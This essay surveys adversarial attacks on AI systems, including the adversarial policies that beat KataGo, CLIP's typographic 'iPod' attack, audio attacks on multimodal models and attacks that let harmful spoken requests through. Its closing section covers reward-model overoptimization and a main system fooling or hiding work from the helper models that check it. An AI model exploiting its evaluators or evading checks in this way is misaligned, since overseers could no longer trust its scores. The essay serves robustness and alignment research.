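Go has rules as precise as those of tic-tac-toe but is far too large to search completely. FAR.AI chose it because its researchers expected Go programs to be unusually hard to exploit. The programs play much better than people, they are trained to beat an adversary, and an opponent can only make legal moves. Ordinary and robust performance also don't conflict in Go, since perfect play would provide both.

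In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. The Go program KataGo has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is ahead, and a search that tries out the promising moves. It learned by playing against itself.

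Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent for the single purpose of beating KataGo:

1. They started with an untrained network and had it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own side's moves, so it did not learn to imitate KataGo.
2. When the attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could put any position to that network but didn't use its internal parameters.
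3. They began with an early, weaker version of KataGo and moved to stronger ones, with deeper search, as the attacker started to win.

The first attacker won on a technicality, by getting KataGo to pass when passing ended the game and lost it under the scoring rules used for computers. Once a simple rule limited when KataGo could pass, the attacker lost all 1,000 games. So the researchers trained another attacker against the patched program, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

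The new attacker lures KataGo into building a large group in the shape of a ring. It then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically puts its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. These are the results against KataGo without the patch:

| Positions KataGo examines per move | Games | Attacker's wins (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 1,000 | 100 |
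| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3 |
| 1 million | 50 | 82 |
| 10 million | 50 | 72 |

KataGo already plays far better than any person when it examines 4,096 positions per move. Examining 10 million takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Deeper search helps, but far too slowly to be a practical defence. The last two rates come from only 50 games each and could easily be off by ten percentage points.

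Amateurs beat the attacking program at Go, but people can learn its trick. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied the recorded games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would practically never lose. Other people have used the same trick to beat several other leading programs.

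The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, won a match against KataGo by two games to one in July 2026. Shin started each game with a two-stone advantage and still wasn't confident of beating KataGo consistently on those terms. An expert who used the trick, rather than playing normally, could beat an earlier KataGo even after giving it a huge head start. Tricks of this kind apparently still work. Ke Jie, who has won eight world titles, said in a livestream that people can beat top programs by "playing dumb", even after giving them nine stones, according to *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a user's column on 凤凰网. The column doesn't specify which programs he meant.

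### Repairs that stop the last attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new version, even when KataGo examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues trained the attacker for about half as long again. The attacker then won 47% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, still by capturing rings.

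Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair further and tried two others. They wanted a program that makes no losing blunder a person would avoid, and that nobody can reliably beat with a cheaply trained attacker. In one repair, an attacker and a defender took turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can connect distant points directly. New attackers got through every time:

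| Defence | Positions examined per move | New attacker's wins (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65 |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42 |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78 |

The attacker with the 81% win rate used less than 5% as much computing power as the defence. It won only 4% of games when the defender examined 4,096 positions, so the nine rounds made the program harder to beat. The attacker with the 42% win rate came from the ninth round and used 26% as much computing power as the defence.

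Nearly all of these attackers used rings, with differences in size, position and the stones inside that hardly matter to a person. One used a new "gift attack", which got the December 2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, in a position where a rule against repeating an earlier board stopped it from taking back what it had lost. This attack won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move but did worse when it searched more deeply.

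Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a known attack takes relatively little computing power. In the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much as learning to resist them. They suggest that a program might become fully robust if it trained against enough different attacks, which would require a way to find them with much less computing power.

In 2025, Ju, Wu and colleagues combined both types of network in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, which lowered what they call the attack probability from 70.44% to 23.91%. However, they measured it on 24 games from the original attacker. Earlier repairs had also stopped that attacker and then failed against new ones, so the result doesn't show that the combined network is robust. David Wu, KataGo's creator, told Go Magic that the program now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions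 it used to get wrong, but that the underlying problem is "still unsolved".

### Is the missing concept general?

KataGo has played far more Go than any person, yet people learn how rings work from a few examples. Wu draws the same contrast, saying that neural networks seem to need examples of nearly every variation. A defender of the necessity claim can argue that people learn so fast because they bring general ideas to the game, such as loops, inside and outside, and being surrounded, which they know from fences and playground games. A system trained only on Go has to build these ideas from the game itself, and it may learn something that works only on the usual positions.

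But the concept KataGo is missing, a ring of stones, belongs to Go and doesn't depend on facts about the world. A person with common sense who has never played Go would lose to KataGo with or without the ring trick, while a novice who knows the rules can learn to defend against it in minutes. Ordinary gaps in training could explain why KataGo lacks the concept. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer says that rings are rare when the program plays itself and that experience with ordinary groups doesn't carry over to them well enough. In *Go has been un-solved*, he suggests that the network learned a simple way of counting the empty points around a group, which he thinks would be right more than 99.9% of the time. The gift attack has a similar explanation, because the rule against repeating a board position almost never changes which move is best.

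This second explanation has better support. KataGo relied on shortcuts that almost always work, and self-play did little to remove them. Training against more varied opponents might remove them without teaching KataGo anything outside Go. Tseng and colleagues mention methods that train against a population of strategies, and others that aim directly for play no opponent can exploit, which have done well in the board game Stratego. Until researchers have tried these methods on Go at full scale, the failed repairs are weak evidence that no narrow repair can work.

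The comparison with people is also unfair to KataGo because its attackers practised at length against a frozen copy that could not learn from its defeats. No human player has faced that, and a person who lost one large ring of stones would watch out for the next. Tseng and colleagues propose letting a program update itself while attackers probe it. This would copy people's ability to keep learning, which is different from knowing a lot about the world.

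To support the claim that robustness requires general knowledge, researchers would have to show that a broadly trained model as strong as KataGo at Go resists newly trained attackers when KataGo doesn't.

### The case for specialists

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that AI developers should stop aiming for generality. They argue that a system with limited resources does better if it devotes them to one kind of task, and that training on unrelated tasks can make a model worse at each. Their main example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and they say the AI that does this should not also be the one that folds laundry.

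They argue that planning is intractable in the worst case for a system that has to cope with every possible environment, but that a specialist can avoid the worst cases altogether by restricting the environments, goals and actions it deals with. Tic-tac-toe is an extreme example of such a restricted domain.

Although this shows that a narrower problem is easier, it doesn't show that a narrow system will be robust. Goldfeder and colleagues report no tests of robustness, and KataGo is the kind of specialist they recommend. They also appeal to a theorem that no learning method is best for every problem. But the theorem gives equal weight to all conceivable problems, including ones with no pattern, while real tasks have a lot in common, which is why pretraining on broad data often helps with a narrow task.

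They also want specialists to start with some knowledge. They expect that a fast-adapting system will learn "generic knowledge" from unlabelled data and use a world model, an internal simulation of what would happen next. Someone who thinks robustness requires general knowledge could agree with much of this, but would disagree about whether the finished specialist still needs that knowledge or only needed it to learn its task.

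### Making the task easier

Engineers can also leave the model as it is and change which inputs it handles. The simplest way is to let it abstain. Suppose a classifier mislabels 50 of 1,000 pictures, and 40 of those errors are among the 100 pictures with the lowest confidence scores. If those 100 go to a person instead, the classifier makes 10 errors on the other 900, and its error rate falls from 5% to 1.1%. However, the person has to label a tenth of the pictures, and label them correctly.

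This works much less well against an attacker, who will look for inputs on which the model is both wrong and confident. KataGo's confidence of over 99% would have given no warning. A guarantee like DensePure's is a better basis for deciding whether to answer or abstain, because a program can calculate $R$ for a new picture without knowing the correct label. But it can only warn of small changes. An attacker may also try to make a system abstain, either to stop it working or to overwhelm its human reviewers with requests.

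Restricting the inputs can also make a narrow system robust. If a bank's telephone menu accepts only the digits 0 to 9, callers can't manipulate it with words, but it can't help a caller whose problem isn't on the menu. A shop till doesn't have to recognise a tin of tomatoes, because the manufacturer has printed a barcode on it. The person who applies the label does the recognition instead, and a thief can still swap the labels.

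Engineers can also make a narrow system robust by redesigning its surroundings. Driverless metro trains have run in Lille since 1983, long before computers could recognise pedestrians reliably. The trains have their own track, and doors along the platform edge keep people off it, so the control system doesn't need a general understanding of how people behave. But such a railway is expensive to build, and its trains can serve only the places the track reaches.

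All of these methods use people's common sense at a different point. For example, someone who understands platforms and children decided where the doors should go. This fits McCarthy's view that a person has to judge where a program without common sense is usable, but counts against the stronger claim that the program itself needs common sense.

### Driverless cars

Public roads are much harder to restrict than railways. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, limits them to areas it has mapped in detail. Its cars carry laser and radar sensors as well as cameras. When a car sends a request for help, remote staff can tell it which lane is open, for example, but they don't steer it.

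In 2025, Waymo's researchers published a comparison of 56.7 million miles driven by its cars with no one at the wheel and human driving in the same cities. The cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. The analysis is the company's own, and the 85% figure is imprecise because serious crashes are so rare. Even a much smaller improvement would be evidence that a system built for one task can drive more safely than people on the roads its developer has chosen.

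Those are averages, and the failures that make the news tend to be unusual. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a rival of Waymo. The taxi braked and hit her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. Almost any driver would know that a person who has just vanished in front of the car may be under it. Although this looks like a good case for common sense, Cruise made a narrow change to the software, so that the car would stay where it was after a crash of this type.

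Other failures had less to do with strange events. In the autumn of 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded about 20 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, including some after the company had updated its software. Waymo issued a recall in December. Every learner driver has to know the rule about school buses, so this was a gap in knowledge of the driving task itself.

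Asking for help works when cars need it one at a time, but it can fail when the same event makes them all need help at once. During a large power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars could treat dead traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes requested confirmation from staff. So many requests came in at once that they piled up, and cars stood blocking the streets. People can also make the cars stop deliberately. In 2023, protesters in the same city found that they could immobilise a driverless taxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet, which a human driver would have got out and removed.

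Developers of self-driving systems have started to add general knowledge to them. In December 2025, Waymo described a system in which one component reacts quickly to the car's sensors and another, a vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini, helps interpret rare scenes such as a burning vehicle ahead. In January 2026, the chip company Nvidia released Alpamayo, a driving model that outputs written reasoning along with a planned path. Nvidia presented it mainly as a model that carmakers can use to train smaller models that run in the car.

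If robustness requires general knowledge, the smaller models should fail on rare events unless they keep most of what the teacher knows. If they lose most of it and still drive as safely as the teacher, including when someone is trying to confuse them, then general knowledge helps people build a robust driving model, but the model doesn't need it to drive.

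## Do vision, sound and language together make a model harder to fool?

The simplest reason to expect a model with vision, sound and language to be harder to fool is that one input can expose a mistake in another, as long as the two don't go wrong together. Driverless cars, for example, carry radar as well as cameras partly because fog that obscures a camera's view hardly affects radar. This benefit comes from using several inputs at once rather than from having learned from several.

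### A camera and a microphone in a barn

Suppose a farmer installs a camera and a microphone in a barn. One program decides from the picture whether there is a cow inside, and another decides from the sound. Each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of the time. They disagree another 18% of the time, and the farmer can then go and look.

Real errors are rarely independent. On a dark, stormy night the camera sees little and the microphone picks up mostly wind. If each program errs with probability $p$ and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, both err with probability

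$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the programs always fail together. At 0.5, both err 5.5% of the time, so the second program removes less than half of the first one's errors instead of nine-tenths. An attacker changes the figures again:

| Situation | Both wrong (%) | Programs disagree (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 1 | 18 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 5.5 | 9 |
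| Attacker controls the picture | 10 | 90 |
| Attacker controls the picture and the sound | 100 | 0 |

An attacker who can make the camera program wrong every time would always fool a system that had only a camera. If the system also has a microphone, the attack succeeds only in the 10% of cases where the sound program errs too, although the farmer has to check the barn in the other 90%. An attacker who controls both inputs always succeeds. Controlling both may not be hard, since one phone playing a video of a cow supplies both the picture and the moo.

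The table assumes that a disagreement leads to a check. Most multimodal models merge the evidence into a single answer instead, and then a second sense can do harm. A standard way to merge two independent pieces of evidence is to add their log-odds. Write $P_c$ and $P_m$ for the probability of a cow according to the camera and microphone programs. If a cow was as likely as not beforehand, the combined probability $P$ satisfies

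$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \ln\frac{P_c}{1-P_c} + \ln\frac{P_m}{1-P_m}$$

Suppose there is a cow in the barn. The camera program estimates the probability of a cow at 95%, but an attacker has driven the sound program's estimate down to 0.01%. The combined probability is about 0.2%, so the system misses a cow that it would have detected with the camera alone.

### Watching the speaker's lips

The best evidence that a second sense helps comes from speech recognition. Noise in a room doesn't change how a speaker's lips look, so sound and video go wrong for largely different reasons. Yeo, Rha and colleagues (2025), in *MMS-LLaMA*, compared versions of one system with and without video of the speaker's mouth. They used recordings of TED talks and added the babble of many voices. At 0 decibels (dB) the speech and the babble are equally strong, and at −5 dB the babble has about three times the power of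 the speech. The scores are word error rates, meaning the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken:

| Babble | Sound only | Sound and video | Errors removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 0.95 | 14 |
| 5 dB | 1.58 | 1.30 | 18 |
| 0 dB | 4.17 | 2.66 | 36 |
| −2 dB | 6.30 | 4.16 | 34 |
| −5 dB | 13.54 | 7.44 | 45 |

Video alone works poorly, with a word error rate of 28.7% for a version that only read lips. Adding video to audio still removed nearly half of the errors in the loudest babble (−5 dB), presumably because lip reading tends to fail on different words than listening does. If the two sources failed independently and the system always picked the correct one when only one was right, the error rate at that noise level would be roughly 0.135 × 0.287, or 3.9%. The actual rate was almost twice that. Some words are probably hard both to hear and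 to lip-read, and a system can't always pick the correct source.

Adding more kinds of input doesn't always help. *Beyond the Mouth* (2026) tested how different parts of the face affect a program's accuracy in recognising spoken sentences. Features from the mouth and lower face raised accuracy by only 0.5 percentage points in clean audio, but by 7.9 points (95% confidence interval 3 to 13) at 0 dB, where sound alone gave 63.4%. Features from the upper face, which shows emotion but little about the words being spoken, lowered accuracy in clean audio from 83.3% to 81.2%. The design of the system also matters. When Yeo and colleagues compressed the sound and video very heavily, the result was worse than their sound-only version at every noise level except −5 dB.

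In very loud noise, a model can be less accurate with sound and video together than with video alone. *Improving Audiovisual Speech Recognition through Synthetic Visual Data Augmentation* (2026) describes a system that did better with sound and video than with sound alone at every level of babble, but below −3 dB it did slightly better with video alone. The gain over sound alone can still be large. *Read My Lips* (2026) reports a word error rate of 95.0% on recordings with restaurant babble at −10 and −5 dB. Noise-removal software that used only the sound did not lower the rate, while a method that combined lip reading with a language model cut it to 51.0%.

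How a system combines its inputs affects how independent they are. If a model mixes sound and video early, noise in the sound affects everything that follows. *Scalable Frameworks for Real-World Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* (2025) compared two ways to correct a transcript made from sound. One used a second transcript made from lip reading alone, and it still removed many errors in very loud noise. The other used a second transcript made from sound and video together, and it worked well in familiar babble but less well when the noise was other speech.

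Another approach is to weight each sense by how certain the model's predictions from it are. The Romanian system in *VSRo-200* (2026) relies less on sound when its sound model's predictions become less certain. Its lip reader is a weak but steady fallback, with a word error rate of 47.8% at every noise level. Weighting by certainty suits ordinary noise, which usually makes predictions less certain. But an attack can make a model both wrong and confident, and this weighting would then make the system rely more on the attacked sense.

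### When someone attacks one of the senses

In *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?* (2021), Tian and Xu trained networks to name which of 11 instruments someone was playing in a video. On 104 test videos, a network that used only sound got 62 right, one that used only pictures got 85, and one that used both got 92.

They then altered only the sound, by an amount people would hardly notice. Under the most effective of three attacks, the joint network, which used both pictures and sound, got 7 videos right. The picture-only network still got 85 because it had no sound input to attack. When they altered only the pictures, the joint network got 2 right and the sound-only network still got 62. In each case the joint network failed even though its unaltered input was good enough to name most of the instruments.

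When the attacker changed both inputs, the results were mixed. Under a weaker attack, the joint network got 16 instrument videos right and the picture-only network 12. On a larger collection of everyday activities such as chopping wood, the joint network scored 8.1% and the picture-only network 18.7%.

People's senses can mislead one another too. In the McGurk effect, people hear one speech sound while they watch a mouth form another, and perceive a third. But people manage well with one sense when another is missing. Tian and Xu suggest that models should learn to recognise which of their inputs is under attack.

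Every extra input also gives an attacker another way to attack the model. Suppose a model has three inputs, each independently withstanding 95% of attacks, and fooling any one of them is enough to fool the model. An attacker who tries all three then succeeds $1 - 0.95^3$, or about 14%, of the time instead of 5%. The real figure depends mostly on the weakest input. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that developers often protect sound less well than text. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) argues that CLIP's text encoder needs its own protection, and gives examples in which an attacker changes only a character or two of a caption.

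Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *SoundBreak*, found the same weakness in newer models that combine sound, video and language. They altered only the sound given to VideoLLaMA2, which answers questions about videos. Adding the same pattern of noise to every recording changed up to 96% of the model's right answers on one set of questions to wrong ones. The rate was only 14% on questions about musical performances, but reached 89% when the researchers developed the noise on such questions. The attacks needed full access to the model and worked much less well on other models.

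Defences exist for sound as well as for pictures. *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (2025) reports that combining sound and vision creates new weaknesses, including attacks that make the two conflict, and that adversarial training designed for both brings large gains. *SARSteer* (2025) protects models that listen to spoken requests. Without it, 24.4% of harmful requests succeeded when an attacker had altered the recording, and the defence cut that rate by about three quarters. Neither method uses the extra sense to expose the attack, although the independence argument gives reason to hope that this could work.

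### An apple labelled "iPod"

CLIP, which did well on sketches and objects at odd angles, is also the best-known model in which words and pictures share concepts. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reports single units in CLIP that respond to one idea in many forms. One responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man.

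Connecting images with words might help a model check one kind of evidence against another, but it also makes a very simple attack possible. If a model treats an object and its written name as the same evidence, anyone can give it false evidence by writing that name on something else. When somebody tapes a piece of paper with the word "iPod" to an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as an iPod with near certainty. OpenAI's *multimodal neurons* describes a unit for finance that responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs, so dollar signs on a photograph of a dog can make CLIP label the dog a piggy bank.

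Rohin Shah thought this example made CLIP look more foolish than it is. The picture does contain the word "iPod", and CLIP had to complete a caption with a single category. It may have represented both the apple and the label but had no way to express both. Gwern Branwen replied with demonstrations in which wording the options more carefully greatly reduced the error. So part of the failure comes from how researchers word the options.

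However, better prompt wording is only a partial remedy. In *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (2025), Qraitem and colleagues searched for text and graphics of the kind found on web pages that would mislead a range of models. Some combinations worked every time. Prompts that accounted for such additions reduced the success rate by at most 15%.

Days after OpenAI published its apple example, Fort tried the reverse in *Pixels still beat text* by giving CLIP correct labels. Fort wrote the names of the ten CIFAR-10 categories by hand and pasted the right one onto each of the 10,000 test photographs. CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%. But pixel changes too small to notice could still make CLIP choose any other category, so the additional evidence for the right answer did not make it robust.

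Fort also restricted which parts of the image could be changed. In one example, a sticker with the word "deer" made CLIP label a bird as a deer. Fort then altered only the pixels outside the sticker, leaving the word legible, and CLIP answered "automobile" with 96% confidence. Changes confined to the sticker often failed, perhaps because a sticker covers so little of the picture. When Fort alternated new stickers with new pixel changes, CLIP's answer seemed to match the most recent change.

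Fort gives examples of these variations but no success rates. More importantly, a label in a photograph isn't really a second sense. CLIP processes the sticker and the bird with the same image encoder, the part of a model that turns a picture into numbers, so whoever controls the pixels controls both pieces of evidence. The experiment resembles the last row of the barn table more than the row above it. It is a reason to doubt that plenty of evidence makes a model safe, but we can learn less from it about a microphone that the attacker can't reach.

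Sharing concepts between vision and language can also spread an error. Fort found in *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime* that a picture altered to match one wrong description also matched related descriptions. A person who mistook a dog for a frog might notice that nothing else about it was froglike, but in CLIP the related concepts tend to be consistent with the mistake.

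### Can a language model correct what it sees?

Multimodal chat models connect an image encoder to a language model that has read about practically everything. One might expect the language model to notice when the encoder reports something absurd. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested this with LLaVA, an open model that normally uses CLIP's encoder. An attacker could shift each colour value by up to eight steps. Caption scores measure how closely the model's descriptions match ones that people wrote, and question scores are percentages of correct answers:

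| Image encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6 | 0 |
| CLIP with later adversarial training on ImageNet | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| Smaller network, adversarial training on ImageNet only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 10.1 |
| Adversarial pretraining on web images and their text | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |

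With the ordinary encoder, the language model gave almost no protection. Prompts warning it of possible or certain manipulation helped only slightly. Adversarial training of the language model and its connection to the encoder lowered the caption score on clean pictures to 54.8 and left the score under attack at zero. These results fit what McDonald and colleagues found for longer reasoning.

With the best encoder in the table, LLaVA kept about half of its accuracy on questions and over 40% of its caption score. Adversarial training of the rest of the model then did help, raising the scores under attack to 43.5 for captions and 30.2 for questions. Malik and colleagues also tried a defence that needs much less computation, adding random noise to each picture before the model processes it. This raised the scores of the ordinary CLIP version from nearly zero to about the level of the robust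 versions. It worked even against an attacker who expected some noise, though not against one who could adapt fully to the defence. Adding noise gives a model no knowledge, so at least some of the original weakness had little to do with a lack of knowledge.

Malik and colleagues conclude that pretraining on both pictures and text is the critical factor in their best results, but their experiment doesn't establish this. The only encoder trained without text was also smaller and was trained only on ImageNet, while the successful ones were trained on a vast collection of web pictures. Any of these differences could explain why it did worse.

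In a second, more closely matched comparison, two large encoders had the same kind of pretraining on web pictures and text, but one then had further adversarial training on ImageNet's labels. Under attack, that encoder's caption score on one collection of photographs was 43.9, compared with 57.2 for the other. Perhaps the link with language helped, and the extra training weakened it. Or the narrow training may have undone some of the benefits of broad training, as it can with natural shifts.

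### More data, more senses or better-joined concepts

A multimodal model might be harder to fool for at least three reasons. It may have learned from more data, or more varied data. It may have a second source of evidence when it is in use. Or it may have learned how the look, sound and name of a thing go together, and use that knowledge to interpret each one better. Only the third reason gives much support to the idea that robustness needs a common-sense understanding drawn from several senses.

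Lip reading helps mainly by providing extra evidence. Mouth movements help most when the sound is bad, and parts of the face that carry little information about words don't help. A system can benefit from this evidence without understanding the conversation.

The evidence that linking concepts more closely across the senses makes a model harder to fool is mixed. Tian and Xu trained two versions of their network, one to represent a video's sound and picture similarly and the other to represent them differently. When they attacked the sound, the version with different representations got 70.2% right and the version with similar ones got 52.9%. When they attacked both sound and picture, the scores were 36.5% and 31.7%. These figures come from their weakest attack and a small test set, but they fit the barn example, in which two programs are most useful when their errors have little in common.

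Studies of CLIP disagree about how much language helps with adversarial training. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (Nguyen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that training guided by category names works well for those categories but poorly for new ones. Training that uses no text, and only keeps CLIP's response to a picture stable, carries over better to unfamiliar data. The two have complementary strengths, and the paper's method combines them.

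Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, replaced the names with full captions and kept the picture-only training goal. They report that their method did better under attack than earlier ones at classifying pictures, captioning them and answering questions about them. Full captions may help because they connect pictures with ideas, or just because they contain more information about each picture than a single word.

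Three experiments could separate the explanations:

1. **Equal data.** Researchers train one model on videos with sound. They train another on the same videos without sound, plus enough additional silent videos to make up for the missing information. If the silent model is just as hard to fool through its pictures, more data explains the gain.
2. **Shuffled pairs.** They train a model on the same pictures and the same sounds, but attach each sound to the wrong picture. The model gets as much data of each kind but can't learn what goes with what. If it is easier to fool than a model with correct pairs, the connections matter.
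3. **Silence in use.** They train a model on both senses, then attack its pictures with the sound switched off. Any advantage that remains over a picture-only model comes from what it learned. Any advantage that disappears came from having a second source of evidence.

In each case, attackers would have to design new attacks for every model and spend the same effort on each. Otherwise a model could look robust just because the attacks were designed for a different one. Fang and colleagues made comparisons of the first kind for captions and natural shifts, and found that varied pictures mattered much more than language. None of the studies of deliberate attacks discussed above controls for data as carefully.

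Even a clear advantage for joined concepts would show only that several senses help. To test whether robustness *requires* them, researchers would have to repeat the first experiment with more and more silent videos and see whether the advantage disappears.

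## What the answer means for alignment research

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend. Which robustness projects they should start now depends partly on whether robust models need general common-sense understanding, and whether that understanding is enough to make models robust. The answers also affect whether those projects would speed up the development of more capable AI.

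### Four combinations

The two claims can combine in four ways:

| Necessity claim | Sufficiency claim | When robustness arrives | Separate work on it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | Together with general capability | Mostly wasted, unless it raises general capability |
| True | False | After general capability, if at all | Useful if the methods carry over to more capable models |
| False | True | With general capability at the latest, perhaps earlier in narrow systems | Useful for systems that people need before then |
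| False | False | Whenever somebody achieves it, in narrow or general systems | Most useful |

If both claims are true, a team can't build a robust gun detector without building a system with general understanding, so successful robustness research is also capability research. An alignment researcher who thinks AI is advancing too fast would then have a reason to avoid it. If both are false, the same team could succeed without advancing general AI, and general systems could remain easy to fool no matter how capable they became.

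In the mixed cases, the value of separate work on robustness depends more on timing. If general understanding is necessary but not sufficient, models will be very capable but still fragile for a period, and methods that researchers develop now could shorten it. If it is sufficient but not necessary, separate work only makes models robust sooner, and its value depends on what would go wrong before they gained general understanding.

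The table treats robustness as all or nothing, but making an attack ten times as expensive can be worthwhile even if a determined attacker still succeeds.

The results of robustness research can also be hard to distinguish from those of capability research. FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* acknowledges that making a model more capable may be one of the easiest ways to make it more robust, so it recommends aiming to close the gap between average and worst-case performance. For example, if a model has 80% clean accuracy and 40% robust accuracy, raising these to 90% and 50% may just be a general improvement, because the gap stays at 40 points. Changing them to 79% and 60% would narrow the gap to 19 points.

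### Why helpers need to be robust first

Many alignment methods use one AI system to train or check another. The helper might score the main system's answers, look for signs of deception or search for inputs that make it misbehave. People use helpers because they can't read millions of answers and may not be able to judge the hardest ones.

A fragile helper is a particular problem when its score is the training signal. Training changes the main system in whatever way raises the score, and fooling the helper raises the score just as well as doing the job does. The main system doesn't need to be clever or have bad intentions. FAR.AI points out that its attacker began to beat KataGo decisively after as little as 0.3% of KataGo's training time, or 6% once KataGo had a defence.

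FAR.AI subjectively rates the risk as high for methods that train a system to score well with a learned judge. It rates the risk as lower for imitation, where a system copies examples of human behaviour and gains little by fooling a helper, but imitation also limits the system to roughly human performance. Tools that only inspect the finished system carry a low to medium risk. But a company whose expensive model fails one check will probably adjust the training and try again rather than scrap the model. If a check wrongly passes a bad system 5% of the time, the chance that at least one bad system passes in ten independent attempts is 40%.

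If robustness requires general understanding, a robust helper would need that understanding, and somebody would have to align the helper too. If it doesn't, researchers could build a robust narrow helper in advance. The claim that general understanding is enough for robustness is less reassuring, because the helpers that shape the first highly capable system generally have to exist before it does.

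### Choosing the best of 60,000 answers

A reward model learns to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a main system relies on one too heavily, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices.

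In the simplest version, the main system writes $n$ answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. A larger $n$ means stronger selection. The measure of how far selection moves the system from its usual output is

$$d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

True quality, measured from a starting point of zero, then follows

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $\alpha$ is how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ is how fast the helper's errors eat into that improvement. With made-up values of 1 for $\alpha$ and 0.25 for $\beta$, the results are:

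| Answers to choose from | $d$ | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Quality peaks when the helper picks from 148 answers. At about 24 million, quality is back to zero, so the answer the helper scores highest is no better than one picked at random, even though its score is higher than ever. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. When they trained the main system with reinforcement learning instead, quality also rose and then fell, along a slightly different curve.

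Ordinary random error in the helper's scores would not explain the fall in quality. If the score were true quality plus independent noise of the same size, both normally distributed, half of any gain in the score would, on average, be a gain in true quality, so quality would keep rising. Either the noise takes a different form, or the helper systematically overrates certain answers, which strong selection then favors.

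Larger reward models were harder to exploit, which is mild support for the view that capability brings robustness. A main system with 6 billion parameters also did not exploit the reward model more than one with 1.2 billion did. This is some evidence against the fear that more capable systems will always be better at exploiting reward models, although both systems are tiny by current standards.

### Before, after or never

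In 2023, FAR.AI gave its subjective probabilities for when researchers will solve adversarial robustness. The dividing line is transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society on a very large scale:

| Researchers solve it | Probability (%) |
|---|---|
| Before transformative AI | 20 |
| After transformative AI | 45 |
| Never | 35 |

So FAR.AI thought it 80% likely that transformative AI would arrive while AI systems were still fragile. The standard for "solved" is also deliberately low, requiring only that nobody can practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. A system could meet it even if attackers could permanently trick the system into giving them 10% more in a trade, or temporarily divert most of its resources, as long as they eventually ran out of such tricks. It could also still mislabel a painted bicycle as a bird.

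An early solution would be best, but a solution just before transformative AI would leave many of the same problems. People could still inspect most of the systems' work, but they could easily miss something small, such as a main system disguising one part of a large network.

If the solution comes afterwards, developers have to protect early systems from outsiders and also protect helpers from the main system. They can guard against outsiders by cutting a system off from the internet or restricting who uses it. These measures don't protect a helper, because it has to interact with the main system to do its job, but developers can limit what the main system learns about it.

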